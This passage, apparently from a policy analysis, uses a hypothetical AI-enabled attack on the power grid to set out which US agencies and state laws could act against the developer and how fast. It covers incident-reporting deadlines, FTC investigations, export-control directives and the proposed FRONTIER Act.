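| The developer | Close the attackers' accounts or withdraw the model | Recall an open model that the attackers had downloaded |
| FBI | Investigate, and search or seize computers with a judge's warrant | Order the developer to withdraw a model |
| CISA | Order civilian federal agencies to protect their own systems, and help utilities that accept | Give orders to a private electricity company |
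| Energy Department | Give orders to grid operators, for 15 days at a time, once the president declares a grid emergency in writing | Use that power on the developer |
| Commerce Department | Use export controls, as in June 2026, and ask CAISI to test the model | Issue an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, which is not law |
| NSA and Pentagon | Share intelligence, act against attackers abroad, and drop the developer as a military supplier | Block the model's sale to the public under Executive Order 14409 |
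| FTC | Demand documents, and ask a judge to halt an unfair or deceptive practice | Shut down a model on its own authority |
| New York | Receive a report from the developer | Manage the national response |
| California | Receive a report, possibly not for two weeks | Compel a report if the attack falls outside the law's definition |
| Illinois | Enforce its new transparency rules | Consult independent audits, which begin in 2028 |

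The people trying to restore the power would have clear legal authority. The Energy Department could tell operators which lines to disconnect, and CISA's experts could help them find the intruders. Civilians would run this part of the response because Congress wrote the grid law years ago, which gives some support for building institutions early.

Authority over the AI model is much less clear. New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) puts the fine for a first violation at up to $1 million. The 72 hours start when the developer discovers the incident on Monday night, so the report might not arrive until Thursday night. California's SB 53 normally allows 15 days, but requires developers to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk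 of death or serious injury.

The developer's lawyers might also conclude that the company owed California nothing. SB 53 covers a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and the incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If the attackers supervised their agents closely, the case might fall outside the definition. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Investigators might have an auditor's report on the developer's safeguards by 2029, but none would exist in January 2027.

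The FTC could start investigating whether the developer had misled customers about those safeguards. The investigation would take months, and the FTC chairman, who would direct it, also sits on Clayton's task force, whose recommendations would be due about two weeks after the blackout.

The White House would probably call the developer. Clayton has described doing this after the visa incident: "We immediately told Anthropic, you need to get in there". Six companies had signed a one-page White House accord in September that Trump called "morally binding", and few chief executives would argue about its legal force during a blackout. The developer might withdraw the model on Monday night without being ordered to, which would leave no decision for a court to review.

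If the developer refused, Commerce could send a directive like the one in June. If the evidence pointed to a foreign government, the president could also declare a national emergency and block dealings with the foreigners involved. Congress would find that emergency as hard to end as the border wall emergency.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could order the same withdrawal just as fast, so the families without heating would notice no difference by Thursday, but the developer could demand a hearing and make the secretary prove that the model was dangerous. In June, the government took Fable 5 off the market without releasing any evidence.
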